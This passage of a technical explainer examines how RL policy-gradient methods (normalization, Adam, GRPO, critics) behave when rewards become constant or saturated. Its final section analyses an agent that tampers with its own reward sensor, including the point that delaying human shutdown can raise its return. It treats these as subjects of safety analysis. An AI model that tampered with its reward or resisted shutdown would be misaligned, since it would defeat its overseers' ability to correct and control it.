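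Their tests on models with 30 billion parameters are harder to interpret. In one of the two models, a baseline with normalization stopped improving on the examination after about 100 steps, while the new method kept improving. But the baseline also lacked the limits on the critic's predictions, so either change, or both, could explain the difference.

### Normalization in ordinary tasks

Researchers had reported problems with normalization years earlier. In *How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget* (2020), Wijmans, Essa and Batra trained simulated robots to reach a given point in scanned houses. They scored each robot from 0 to 100 on how often it succeeded and how direct its route was, and ran every setting five times.

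With a small image-processing network, normalization lowered the score in almost every setting after 75 million steps. The worst case was a robot with only a colour camera, trained with a larger PPO clip range. Its score fell from 63 without normalization to 11 with it in one collection of houses, and from 38 to 0 in another. With a larger network, normalization made no statistically significant difference to the best version from each run. But it made training unstable with both networks, and performance sometimes collapsed and soon recovered.

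The researchers suspected that advantages were very small early in training, so that dividing by their standard deviation caused sudden large gradients. To test this, they kept the divisor from falling below 1 and replaced each minibatch's statistics with moving averages. The small network's score rose from 11 to 62, almost as high as without normalization. This supports their suspicion, although they changed two things at once. The temporary collapses later in training continued, so a small divisor cannot be the whole explanation.

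Other studies found benefits or little effect. Wijmans and colleagues cite a study of simulated control tasks from the same period with mixed results. A much larger experiment by Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, compared several kinds of normalization in PPO on five simulated movement tasks. It tried 625 combinations of settings, with 200 runs for each combination and task. Every kind of advantage normalization improved performance when the researchers tuned the settings separately for each task, but also made the results depend more on that tuning.

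These findings are compatible with those of Qi and colleagues. While some actions are still clearly better than others, normalization keeps updates at a useful size regardless of the reward's units. It becomes a problem when the real differences have nearly disappeared and most of what remains is error. The tasks in these studies rarely reached that point, and their reward was never constant, so the results provide little evidence about constant reward.

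### Floors and running statistics

The simplest remedy is to leave out the division, which keeps small advantages small. But the size of the gradient then depends on the scale of the reward.

A floor on the divisor is a compromise. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, use one in DreamerV3, a system that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined experience. It divides advantages by

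max(1, S)

where S is a running average of the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns. Large returns shrink to a standard range, but small ones stay as they are.

Hafner and colleagues designed this for tasks in which rewards are rare. Most returns are then nearly equal, and dividing by their tiny spread would amplify the errors of the networks that predict them. The amplified noise could outweigh the bonus for varied behaviour, so the policy would stop exploring before it found a reward. The same reasoning applies to a pinned reward. If all returns are equal, S falls to zero, the divisor stays at 1, and an advantage of one millionth remains one millionth.

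But the floor has to suit the task. If all the real differences in return are around 0.001, a floor of 1 leaves them that small, and the policy may learn from them very slowly.

Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, added this kind of scaling to PPO and tested it on 57 Atari games and 35 control tasks. It did not generally improve performance. In Atari, it helped slightly with the original scores and hurt slightly when each reward was limited to between −1 and 1. It worked best with the usual advantage normalization, but that combination brings back the division by a small batch spread that the floor is supposed to prevent.

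Running statistics replace the standard deviation of the current batch with an average over many batches. Whether they help depends on how quickly the advantages shrink. If the running variance keeps 99% of its old value at each update, the running standard deviation can fall by at most 0.5% per update. When the critic uses a running average of rewards and closes 10% of the gap at each update, the advantages shrink much faster than the divisor, and the updates shrink toward zero. With the slow TD critic from the earlier example, the errors shrink by only 0.1% per update. The running standard deviation falls at the same rate, so the spread of the normalized errors stays at about 0.9.

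Many PPO programs also rescale the reward or the return before it reaches the critic. Sullivan and colleagues describe the usual method as dividing returns by an exponentially decaying standard deviation, which amplifies noise when that deviation is small. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) addresses a related difficulty, which is that adding a constant to every reward leaves the variance of the rewards unchanged but can greatly change the size of the returns.

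Under a constant reward, the usual method of dividing returns by their running standard deviation can make the scaled return rise without end. Suppose the return is always 100 and its running variance falls by 1% per update. The divisor then falls by about 0.5% per update, so the scaled return grows by about 0.5%. A critic that closes 10% of the gap between its estimate and the scaled return at each update stays about 5% too low. Every advantage is therefore positive and growing, and every update is committal. Subtracting the batch mean would remove this shared error, and a limit on the scaled return or a floor on the divisor would stop the growth.

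### What Adam does with small gradients

So far, a step in the direction of the gradient has been proportional to the gradient's size. Most deep-learning programs use Adam instead, an optimizer that Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2015. Adkins and colleagues, for instance, trained both the policy and the critic with it. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square. At the standard settings, one update is

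m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

step = α × m / (√v + ε)

Here α is the learning rate, and Adam has its own ε, usually also 10⁻⁸. Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero, but this correction matters only early in training.

If every gradient becomes a thousand times smaller, Adam's m and √v eventually do too, and the step returns to its former size. Small advantages can therefore do harm even without advantage normalization. A steady gradient gives steps of about α even when it is tiny, provided it is well above ε. Pure noise gives steps of about a quarter of α, because positive and negative gradients partly cancel in m.

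Over T updates, noise typically moves a parameter by α × √T, while a steady gradient moves it by α × T. With α = 0.0003 and a million updates, these distances are 0.3 and 300. Over many updates, a tiny critic error that always points the same way can change a policy far more than noise of the same size.

Adam takes time to adjust to smaller gradients, because v keeps 99.9% of its value at each update and √v falls by at most 0.05%. If the gradients shrink faster than that, the steps shrink too. The TD errors that fell by 0.1% per update halved every 693 updates, and Adam's steps would halve about every 1,400.

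This delay can make a policy look frozen before it starts to move again. Suppose the sensor jams, the gradients suddenly fall to one ten-thousandth of their former size, and critic errors keep them at that level. At first, Adam's steps are also about ten thousand times smaller, because v still reflects the old gradients. After about 18,000 updates, the old gradients' contribution to v has decayed enough that the steps are back to nearly their old size. Someone who checked the policy a thousand updates after the jam could easily conclude that learning had stopped.

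Even gradients of exactly zero do not stop Adam at once. The running average m loses 10% at each update but keeps moving the parameter in its old direction. If the earlier gradients were steady, the remaining steps add up to

α × (0.9/√0.999 + (0.9/√0.999)² + …) ≈ 9α

or about nine more full steps. If the earlier gradients were noise, the total is typically about two steps, in a random direction. This movement ends by itself. In a program that skips the optimizer entirely when a batch has no signal, m stays in memory and affects the next update that does take place.

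Adam takes a large step at the first nonzero gradient after a long run of zeros. By then v has decayed almost to zero, so the new gradient g determines both averages, with m equal to 0.1g and √v about 0.032g. The first step is therefore about 3.2α, and momentum in later steps brings the total to about 32α. A single rounding error can have this effect if it is well above ε and the run of zeros was long enough.

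Adam's ε limits this amplification when gradients are small enough, much as ε does in advantage normalization. With ε = 10⁻⁸, a steady gradient of 10⁻⁶ gives 99% of a full step, one of 10⁻⁹ gives 9%, and one of 10⁻¹¹ gives 0.1%. The limit can matter sooner in large networks, where the gradient is spread over many parameters. If a gradient of total length 0.1 is spread evenly over 1.5 billion parameters, each parameter's gradient is about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶. If the advantages then become a thousand times smaller, it falls to 2.6 × 10⁻⁹, and the steps are about a fifth of full size. Setting ε to 10⁻⁵ would reduce them to less than a thousandth of full size, but would also slow learning from real differences.

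Adam rescales the whole gradient, including parts that do not come from reward. When the advantages disappear, the remaining gradient may come only from a bonus for varied behaviour or a penalty for leaving a reference model, and Adam can then turn it into full-sized steps. Weight decay, which shrinks the network's parameters directly, can also change the policy without any advantage.

### Steps of fixed length

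Dividing each sampled gradient by its own length is a more extreme form of rescaling because it makes every step the same length. In the 2021 paper that introduced the committal rate, Mei and colleagues prove that this rule can converge to always choosing any one action, including the worst. Like their proof for the natural policy gradient, this one does not rely on differences between rewards, so it also covers constant reward.

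For the robot with two stored logits and any positive reward, the rule is simple:

Δx = +√2 × α after sweeping

Δx = −√2 × α after waiting

The average change is √2 × α × (2p − 1), which is zero only at p = 0.5. Unlike plain REINFORCE and the natural policy gradient, this rule on average pushes the policy towards whichever action is already more likely, even under constant reward. Mei and colleagues show that the same bias can prevent the policy from learning the better of two actions. If that action has a probability below 0.5, the average step makes it even less likely.

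Like the natural policy gradient, the rule locks in because each sweep raises x by a fixed amount, however likely the robot already is to sweep. With α = 0.1 and a starting probability of 0.9, the paper's bound gives at least an 18% chance that the robot sweeps at every step. Multiplying the actual probabilities gives about 44%.

A robot that does wait occasionally still locks onto one action eventually. Starting from p = 0.6, it ends up always sweeping in about 86% of runs and always waiting in the other 14%. Starting from p = 0.9, it almost never ends up always waiting. Linear reward-inaction locks onto sweeping in 60% of runs from the first starting point and 90% from the second. Fixed-length steps therefore tend to turn a mild preference into a permanent one, even when both actions earn the same reward.

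Adam differs slightly from this rule because it divides by an average over roughly the last thousand gradients instead of by the current one. While the robot still takes both actions often, that average hardly depends on the latest action, so the bias towards the likelier action is small. But if the robot has done nothing but sweep for a long time, recent gradients are similar, and Adam's steps approach a fixed size.

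Suppose such a robot has a constant advantage of 1, because it has no baseline, and a learning rate of 0.0003. As long as it keeps sweeping, its probability of waiting halves about every 2,000 updates. If it already waits only three times in 10,000, and v no longer reflects any earlier waits, its probabilities of waiting, summed over all later updates, come to about 0.9. The robot therefore has roughly a 40% chance of sweeping without interruption until the gradients become as small as Adam's ε. From then on, the probability of waiting falls only as 1/t. In exact arithmetic, the robot is therefore certain to wait again eventually, but the chance that it does so in the next trillion updates is below 0.1%.

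## Groups of answers that all receive the same reward

Many developers now train language models with GRPO, which has no critic. It applies the normalization formula within each group of G answers to the same prompt, often eight:

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean) / (s + ε)

Here rᵢ is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation s are computed from the rewards in its group. Every token of the answer gets the same advantage. In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

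*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives the method as REINFORCE with the group mean as its baseline. The mean includes the answer's own reward, so it doesn't quite meet Williams's condition. But without the division by s, this only multiplies the average update by (G − 1)/G, which is 7/8 for a group of eight.

Normalizing any set of equal values gives zeros, so if all eight answers earn 1, or all eight earn 0, every advantage is exactly zero. Such a group is called degenerate. When rewards are exactly 0 or 1, the computed mean of a degenerate group has no rounding error for the division to enlarge.

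If a model tampers with its checker so that every answer earns 1, the reward contributes nothing to the gradient for any sample, not just on average. This happens from the first batch on, because there is no critic that must first learn to predict the new reward.

When every answer in a group receives the same reward, the penalty for leaving the reference model still affects the update, as Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *EP-GRPO*. Momentum and weight decay do too, as Aphale and Liu (2026) note in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*.

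### How often groups agree

If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, and its answers are independent, the probability of a degenerate group is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

| Chance of a correct answer | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 92% | 85% |
| 0.999 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.4% |

Aphale and Liu calculate that most groups of eight are degenerate when p is below 0.083. By symmetry, the same is true when p is above 0.917.

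An estimate based on a model's average success rate can badly understate the share of degenerate groups. If a model always solves half of its prompts and never solves the other half, its average is 0.5, yet every group is degenerate. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026), Nie, Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The average success rate was 0.325. If every prompt had that success rate, 56% of groups of two would be degenerate, but they found 90%.

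In one training run with groups of four, all four answers received the same reward in 69% of the 800 logged groups. They were all wrong in 54.75% of the groups and all correct in 14.5%. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports rates between 28% and 45% across six models with groups of eight. For one of these models, with 1.5 billion parameters, the answers were all wrong in 24.8% of groups and all correct in 15.2%.

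The rate does not necessarily fall as training goes on. In a run of 16,882 steps on competition mathematics, again with groups of eight, Yu and colleagues found that the share of steps with degenerate groups rose from 53.6% early on to 61.8% late. They conclude that further training does not remove the problem. But the share would also rise if the model learned to solve more of its training problems on every attempt. In *TRiMS*, Bian, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted all-wrong and all-correct groups separately. All-wrong groups made up more than half of the total early in training and then declined, while all-correct groups persisted throughout.

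Only a group in which every answer is correct resembles a reward stuck at its maximum, and it usually comes from a prompt the model has nearly mastered. If every answer is wrong, the model may still have a lot to learn on that prompt.

### One failure in eight

Suppose seven of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation s is 0.331, so the incorrect answer gets an advantage of −0.875/0.331 = −2.65 and each correct answer gets +0.38. Programs that divide by G − 1 when they compute the standard deviation get −2.47 and +0.35.

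Let x be the log-odds of a correct answer. The score is 1 − p for a success and −p for the failure. The seven successes contribute 7 × 0.38 × (1 − p) and the failure contributes 2.65 × p. Since 7 × 0.38 ≈ 2.65, the total is 2.65 for any p, and the average over the eight answers is 0.33. A single failure in the group therefore has the same effect on x whether the model fails one time in ten or one time in a thousand.

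But failures become rarer as p rises. At p = 0.99, 92% of groups contribute nothing, and the average gradient in x over all groups is about 0.026. Without the division by s, it would be 0.009. If the program instead normalized over a large batch of answers to this prompt, as many PPO programs do, it would be about 0.10. Dividing by a group's own spread cannot produce an update when all its rewards are equal. Near saturation, learning therefore continues in occasional full-sized steps, and GRPO's average update still shrinks in proportion to the failure rate.

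Dividing by a group's own standard deviation can harm training when one answer's reward differs from the rest. If all eight answers in a group are correct but the checker wrongly rejects one, training pushes the model away from that answer with a weight of 2.65. Bian and colleagues encountered the opposite case, in groups of 16 where correct answers were rare because the program cut long answers short. A single correct answer in a group got an advantage of 3.75. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead halved the largest advantage to 1.88. With the group's standard deviation, the training reward dropped sharply near step 280 and accuracy on a competition test fell below 5% in mid-training. Accuracy stayed above 10% with the batch's standard deviation.

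### Training on a single problem

The best-known evidence that learning continues near saturation comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on one mathematics problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. Each step used 128 copies of the problem with eight answers to each, 1,024 in total. The model's accuracy on MATH500, a standard test, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, as high as when they trained it on 1,209 problems that included this one.

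Accuracy on the training problem reached nearly 100% before step 100, but average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With a different training problem, average test accuracy rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalization.

It does not contradict GRPO's exact zero under constant reward, because rewards still vary when accuracy is close to 100%. At p = 0.99, about 10 of the 128 groups in each step contain a failure, and only about one step in 30,000 has no failures. Even at p = 0.999, nearly two steps in three contain at least one failure.

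It is harder to say whether those rare failures caused the later gains. Wang and colleagues removed parts of the loss one at a time and showed that the policy-gradient term produces most of the improvement over the whole run. But their program also included a small bonus for varied answers and a small penalty for moving away from the reference model, and both still apply when every reward is 1. The bonus alone, with no reward, raised MATH500 accuracy by 27 points. Much of the improvement also came from learning to present answers in the expected format. According to the conference version of the paper, only 8.6 of the 37.6 points gained on MATH500 go beyond formatting.

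Late in training, after about 1,400 steps, the model's reasoning on the sail problem turned into long multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in, though its answers to test problems remained readable. A checker that tests only the final number gives readable and unreadable solutions the same reward, so the reward does nothing to keep the style of the solution from changing.

Later studies found gains from single examples in some settings but not others. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem also improved reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) repeated the experiment with logic puzzles. The models got better at the type of puzzle they had trained on, but not at other types.

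The extra gains after saturation may disappear with larger training sets. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained for 20 passes over a standard set of mathematics problems. After the fifth pass, its success rate on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, but its accuracy on held-out problems stayed at about 72%. When Wang and colleagues trained on all 1,209 problems, test performance began to drop before training accuracy had levelled off.

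The way researchers measure late gains can also exaggerate them. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) defines the gain after saturation as the best later score minus the score at saturation. This difference is never negative, and because test scores fluctuate, it will usually be positive even if the model has stopped improving.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, tested saturation more directly by training a model on only about 4,300 problems that it had answered correctly eight times out of eight. Plain GRPO raised the average score on eight tests from 28.2 to 28.9 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 35.8 to 38.7 for a 4-billion-parameter model. Some gain is plausible even here, because a problem that the model solves 95% of the time has a two-in-three chance of passing this filter and still produces some failures during training.

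*What Broke & Why* (2026) suggests checking during a run whether rewards still vary within groups. If the answers in each group all start receiving the same reward early on, there is no learning signal left. If rewards still vary but their average is close to a ceiling, the model has learned most of what it can from the task, and changing the settings mostly adds noise.

### Scores from reward models

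Many tasks have no automatic checker, so developers use a reward model, a network trained to predict how much people would like an answer. It gives almost every answer a slightly different score, so the rewards in a group are rarely all identical. If four answers score 0.999 and four score 1.000, the standard deviation is 0.0005 and the advantages are −1 and +1 respectively, as long as ε is much smaller than 0.0005. The group therefore trains the model as strongly as one with four failures and four successes.

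*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each score as the answer's true quality plus noise. The variance of the scores in a group is then roughly the variance in quality plus the variance of the noise. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores gives every prompt the same total weight.

Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards does harm by changing how much groups count relative to each other, though it leaves the proportion of noise within each group unchanged. Suppose the answers to one prompt differ in quality by about 1, the answers to another do not differ at all, and the reward noise is 0.01 for both. Without the division, advantages for the first prompt are about 100 times as large as those for the second. With it, they are the same size, so pure noise influences the update as much as real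 differences in quality.

Li and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. Leaving out the division raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test in which another model compares answers, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On creative-writing prompts from another test, it rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, although the margins of error overlap slightly. The answers also became a little more varied. In mathematics with rewards of 0 and 1, the division made little difference, as expected if the checker is reliable.

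These rewards were far from constant, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show how severe the effect is near the maximum reward. It could be worse there than random noise, because a reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so its small errors do not average out over repeated samples. If it gives slightly higher scores to answers with bullet points, training will steadily push the model toward bullet points once the larger differences in reward are gone. A model whose answers always score above 0.999 would keep changing in response to differences of less than 0.001.

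### Putting an advantage back

Since degenerate groups waste computing time, researchers have looked for ways to learn from them. The simplest is to give every answer in an all-correct group an advantage of +1. Because a constant advantage averages to zero over all the answers a policy might give, this may seem to have no average effect. But the program applies it only to groups that turned out all correct, and that selection changes the average:

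1. A group is all correct with probability pᴳ.
2. Each answer in such a group is a random draw from the correct answers alone. The average score of such a draw is the sum of (π(y)/p) ∇log π(y) over correct answers y, which equals ∇p/p.
3. The average update is therefore pᴳ × ∇p/p = pᴳ⁻¹ ∇p, which is 1/G times the gradient of pᴳ.

The update performs gradient ascent on pᴳ, the probability that all G answers are correct, so the constant still trains the policy as long as some answers can fail. At p = 0.99 and G = 8, the gradient in x is pᴳ(1 − p), or about 0.009, which is about as large as the gradient from the mixed groups without division by s.

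At p = 1, wrong answers have no probability left to lose, so ∇p and the average update are both zero. Individual sampled updates can still be nonzero, so the policy follows a random walk, as in REINFORCE without a baseline. Even below p = 1, the constant makes the model favour the correct answers it happened to sample over equally correct ones it didn't.

Nie and colleagues prove the corresponding result for all-wrong groups, where giving every answer an advantage of −1 performs gradient ascent on the probability that at least one of G answers is correct. They recommend a rule called Sign, which gives every correct answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of the other answers in the group. If the reward r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this advantage is 2r − 1 = 2(r − 0.5), so Sign is REINFORCE with a fixed baseline of 0.5 and a doubled step size.

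In the main experiment, with groups of four and 200 training steps, Sign reached 73.8% on the GSM8K test, averaged over seven runs. The version that used the group's mean and standard deviation reached 28.4%, barely above the untrained model's 25.5%. With groups of eight, the gap narrowed to about four points, with Sign at 85.8% and the group-based version at 81.7%. This fits the paper's explanation, because the answers in a larger group are less likely to all receive the same reward. However, the runs with groups of eight also had a shorter limit on answer length and accumulated gradients over more answers.

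The 45-point gap probably overstates how much more mathematics the model learned. Those figures come from taking the model's most likely token at each step. When Nie and colleagues sampled answers to 200 of the test questions, the untrained model was right 81.4% of the time, the group-based version 85.3% and Sign 93.2%. A model that gets four in five right with sampling but one in four without it is probably losing points in the second case for reasons such as format or length. On the harder MATH-500 problems with groups of eight, Sign did worse than the group-based version, with 29.3% against 32.3%, and its three runs ranged from 21% to 43%. Nie and colleagues did not compare Sign with methods that filter out degenerate groups.

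Their results also provide little evidence about constant high reward, because most of the degenerate groups in their log contained only wrong answers. When Sign succeeded, the share of all-wrong groups fell from 70% to 10%.

He and colleagues did test all-correct and all-wrong groups separately. Their method adds made-up "virtual" rewards to a degenerate group before computing its mean and standard deviation. If just over half of the groups in a batch are degenerate, each degenerate group of eight answers gets six virtual rewards. Their formula then gives every answer an advantage of about +0.73 in an all-correct group and −0.73 in an all-wrong one. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, plain GRPO reached 58.6% on MATH-500. The score rose to 63.2% with virtual rewards in only the all-wrong groups, 60.8% with them in only the all-correct groups, and 67.2% with them in both. The gain from all-correct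 groups is about one and a half times the typical variation between runs, so it may be real, but it is clearly smaller than the gain from all-wrong groups.

The baseline, plain GRPO, looks weak in some of the paper's other results. It lowered accuracy on GSM8K in all six models, in one case from 80% to 50%, and in five of the six the new method also ended with lower accuracy than the untrained model. The paper also reports that the rate of degenerate groups in the first 100 steps explains 62% of the variation in final accuracy across 245 runs. But the runs differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, which can all affect both the rate of degenerate groups and final accuracy, so the correlation does not show that degenerate groups caused the poor results.

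Yang and colleagues offer the clearest test of a constant positive advantage, because they trained only on problems that the model could already solve. They added k zeros to each group's rewards before computing the statistics, which gives every answer in an all-correct group of eight an advantage of √(k/8). With three zeros, the advantage is +0.61, and the smaller model scored 30.7, compared with 28.9 for plain GRPO. The larger model scored 35.9, which was no better than before training, compared with 38.7 for plain GRPO. With two zeros, it scored only 32.9. The derivation allows for both outcomes, because the constant strengthens both a small useful push and a random preference among correct answers.

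Replacing two of the eight answers with deliberately wrong ones worked better, giving the best average for both models (31.5 and 41.2). The researchers asked the model to write an incorrect solution, then trained it as though that solution were an ordinary answer to the problem. The answers in such a group differ in correctness, a difference that a constant cannot create.

*Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) replaces the group's success rate with a baseline of (c + 1)/(n + 2), where c of the n answers were correct. If all eight answers in a group are correct, the baseline is 0.9, so each answer's reward is 0.1 above it. If all eight are wrong, the baseline is 0.1, so each reward is 0.1 below it. The full method cuts the computation needed for training by about 48% without losing accuracy, but it also changes how many answers each prompt gets and which ones the program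 keeps, so the saving can't be attributed to the baseline.

### Finding other differences between correct answers

Another approach ranks correct answers by something besides correctness. Yang and colleagues added a score for how much each answer's reasoning differed from the rest of the group's, but both models averaged lower than with plain GRPO. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, rewarded correct answers for being unlike earlier ones and reported an average gain of 4 points over GRPO on six mathematics tests.

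The two methods add their bonuses at different points, which may matter a lot. Yang and colleagues add λ times the diversity score to the reward before GRPO's normalization. In an all-correct group, every answer has the same basic reward, so only the diversity score varies, and dividing by its standard deviation cancels λ. Diversity then determines a full-sized update, however small λ is. Hu and colleagues add their bonus after normalization, so a small bonus stays small. This is only a possible explanation, because the experiments also used different training problems, and Hu and colleagues included hard ones.

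Yu and colleagues describe a method, RL-ZVP, that uses the policy's entropy at each token to compute advantages for groups whose answers all receive the same reward. If every possible answer earned the reward, these advantages would not move the policy in any consistent direction. The entropy at each point depends on the text so far and not on the token the model then chooses, so the average update there is still zero. The policy would follow a random walk, taking the largest steps where it was least certain.

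Yu and colleagues' method uses how far the policy has moved from a reference model. In a correct answer, it most strongly reinforces the tokens that the policy has become more certain about than the reference model. If every answer counted as correct, this could keep strengthening changes that training had already made to the policy.

### Sampling until a group is mixed

DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO from 2025, keeps the same advantage formula but discards degenerate groups and samples new ones until the batch is full of mixed groups. In a comparison by He and colleagues on a 7-billion-parameter model, this required 1.8 times as many answers as GRPO and used 54% of them for training. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 65.0% to 68.3%. Dropping the degenerate groups without replacing them gave 67.1% and required no extra answers.

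Hu and colleagues object that discarding all-wrong groups throws away the hardest problems, from which a model could learn the most. For these groups, their method picks a promising partial solution from a failed answer and has the model continue from there. The objection is weaker for all-correct groups, where the model has little left to learn.

Filtering out groups with identical rewards changes the update near saturation. At p = 0.99 and G = 8, the program must sample about 13 groups to find a mixed one. Plain GRPO averages that group's gradient with 12 zeros, while DAPO fills the batch with mixed groups, which raises the average gradient in x from 0.026 to 0.33. The update then no longer shrinks as the model approaches perfect accuracy, even if the remaining failures are really the checker's mistakes. If every answer earns 1, however, the program never finds a mixed group and must either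 keep sampling forever or stop with nothing to train on.

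## What this means for an agent that controls its reward

The argument that an agent in control of its own reward would fall idle has five steps:

1. The reward is constant.
2. Every action therefore leads to the same return.
3. Every advantage is therefore zero.
4. The parameters therefore stop changing.
5. The agent therefore goes idle.

The environment determines whether the reward is constant and mostly determines whether the returns are equal, while the learning algorithm determines whether the advantages reach zero and whether the parameters stop changing. Whether the agent is idle depends on what its policy was doing when it stopped changing.

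### From constant reward to fixed parameters

A constant reward is most plausible when no later action can undo the tampering, as with a sensor welded so that it always reads 1. If a robot has to hold down a lever to keep the sensor jammed, its reward drops whenever it lets the lever slip, and it can still learn from those drops.

Constant rewards give equal returns if the task has a fixed length or never ends. This may not hold for an agent that has taken over its reward, because people may try to switch it off. Actions that delay the shutdown then have higher returns, even though the reward is 1 at every step.

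When rewards are identical, GRPO's advantages are zero from the first batch because it subtracts the group's mean from each reward. With a critic, advantages get close to zero after a delay. They never approach zero in REINFORCE without a baseline, so the policy keeps drifting.

Even when all advantages are zero, other parts of the training update can still change the parameters. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of language models trained as agents, found that rewards for the same prompt became more alike late in training. It concludes that when most prompts have little variation in reward, regularization dominates the direction of the update, even if developers have tuned it carefully. Regularization here includes the penalty for moving away from a reference model and the bonus for varied answers. Advantage normalization and Adam can also turn tiny errors in the advantages into large parameter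 updates.

The first four steps can all hold at once. If a model trains with GRPO on a checker that always returns 1, with no penalties, bonuses or weight decay, its parameters stop changing once the optimizer's remaining momentum has decayed.

### What a frozen policy does

The weakest step in the argument is from fixed parameters to an idle agent, because a frozen policy keeps its existing behaviors, including those that secured the reward.

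If the tampering needs upkeep, a long run of perfect reward suggests that the policy is still doing that upkeep. An idle robot would let go of the lever, and its reward would drop. To have at least an even chance of 1,000 rewards in a row, the robot must hold the lever with a probability of at least 0.9993 at each step.

A better argument for idleness assumes that the robot keeps learning. Suppose the sensor needs no upkeep and the program subtracts 0.01 from the reward for the energy each sweep uses. Waiting then has a slightly higher return. When the robot is equally likely to sweep or wait, the expected gradient towards waiting is 0.0025, a hundredth of the gradient towards sweeping when the sensor worked. The robot would slowly learn to do nothing, because a small difference in reward remained after the tampering.

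In the experiments of *Satisfied, Not Solving*, agents that could use one action to reset all their simulated needs at will did not become idle, but they rarely solved the task. They had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Their three needs grew over time, and they earned reward for relieving them. With the resetting action available, 2 of 80 training runs solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

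The trained agents collected 93–96% of the maximum reward available from relief. They reached the key in most episodes but opened the door only about 15% of the time. Their choices were close to random. The typical run ended with an entropy between 1.84 and 1.94, and the maximum for seven actions is 1.95. Depending on the settings, the agents used the reset on 6–27% of steps, compared with 14% for purely random choice.

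These policies may have stayed near random because random behaviour already earned a high reward. An agent that presses the reset once every seven steps keeps its needs low without learning anything. *Satisfied, Not Solving* proposes this explanation but does not test it. The experiment also doesn't show what vanishing updates do, because the reward never became constant: a reset earns more reward when needs are high. Most of the agents had no skill to lose either. Of the 77 runs that reached the goal at some point and later failed, only 7 had partly learned the task beforehand.

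### One agent from discovery to interruption

Suppose the robot learns with a TD critic, with γ = 0.99 and a critic step size of 0.1. It earns 0.8 per step on average, so the critic predicts 80. One day it happens to jam the sensor and receives a reward of 1. If the critic values the next state at 80 as well, the TD error is

1 + 0.99 × 80 − 80 = 0.2

This makes jamming slightly more likely. The incentive can become much stronger if the critic's input includes whether the sensor is jammed. Say a technician repairs the sensor every night, and each day lasts thousands of steps. The critic gradually learns that the jammed state is worth about 100. When the robot next jams a working sensor, the TD error is 1 + 99 − 80 = 20, a hundred times as large as the first time. The error stays positive until the robot jams the sensor so routinely that the critic's value for the working state already reflects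 it.

Suppose the technician stops coming and the sensor stays jammed. If the critic still predicts only 80, it reinforces whatever the robot does while its prediction climbs to 100. After about 8,500 updates, the TD error has shrunk from 0.2 to a value too small to change the critic's prediction after rounding. With plain gradient steps and no normalization, the policy is effectively frozen by then.

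Then one reward fails to arrive. The critic predicts 100 and expects the rewards to resume, so the TD error is

0 + 0.99 × 100 − 100 = −1

If the reward ends permanently because someone shuts the robot down, no future value remains:

0 + 0 − 100 = −100

The critic's error is the full −100 at once only if the program marks the state as final or the critic already predicts zero future reward from it. If the rewards stop and everything else looks the same as before, the first error is −1 and each later error is slightly closer to zero. The errors add up to −1,000 by the time the prediction has fallen to zero.

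Either way, learning restarts, and the update makes the action just taken less likely, whether or not it caused the interruption. Suppose the robot sweeps with probability 0.9, stores a logit for each action and has a policy step size of 0.1. If it was sweeping when the single reward went missing, that probability falls to 0.898. If it was sweeping when the reward ended permanently, the error of −100 lowers the probability to about 0.55. If it was waiting instead, the same error raises the log-odds of sweeping by 18, and the probability of waiting drops to about one in 600 million.

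After a single missed reward, the critic's prediction dips to 99.9 and then climbs back to 100. Since the prediction ends where it started, the errors must add up to zero. The missed reward produces an error of −1, so the thousands of tiny positive errors that follow add up to 1. These slightly reinforce whatever the robot does while the prediction recovers.

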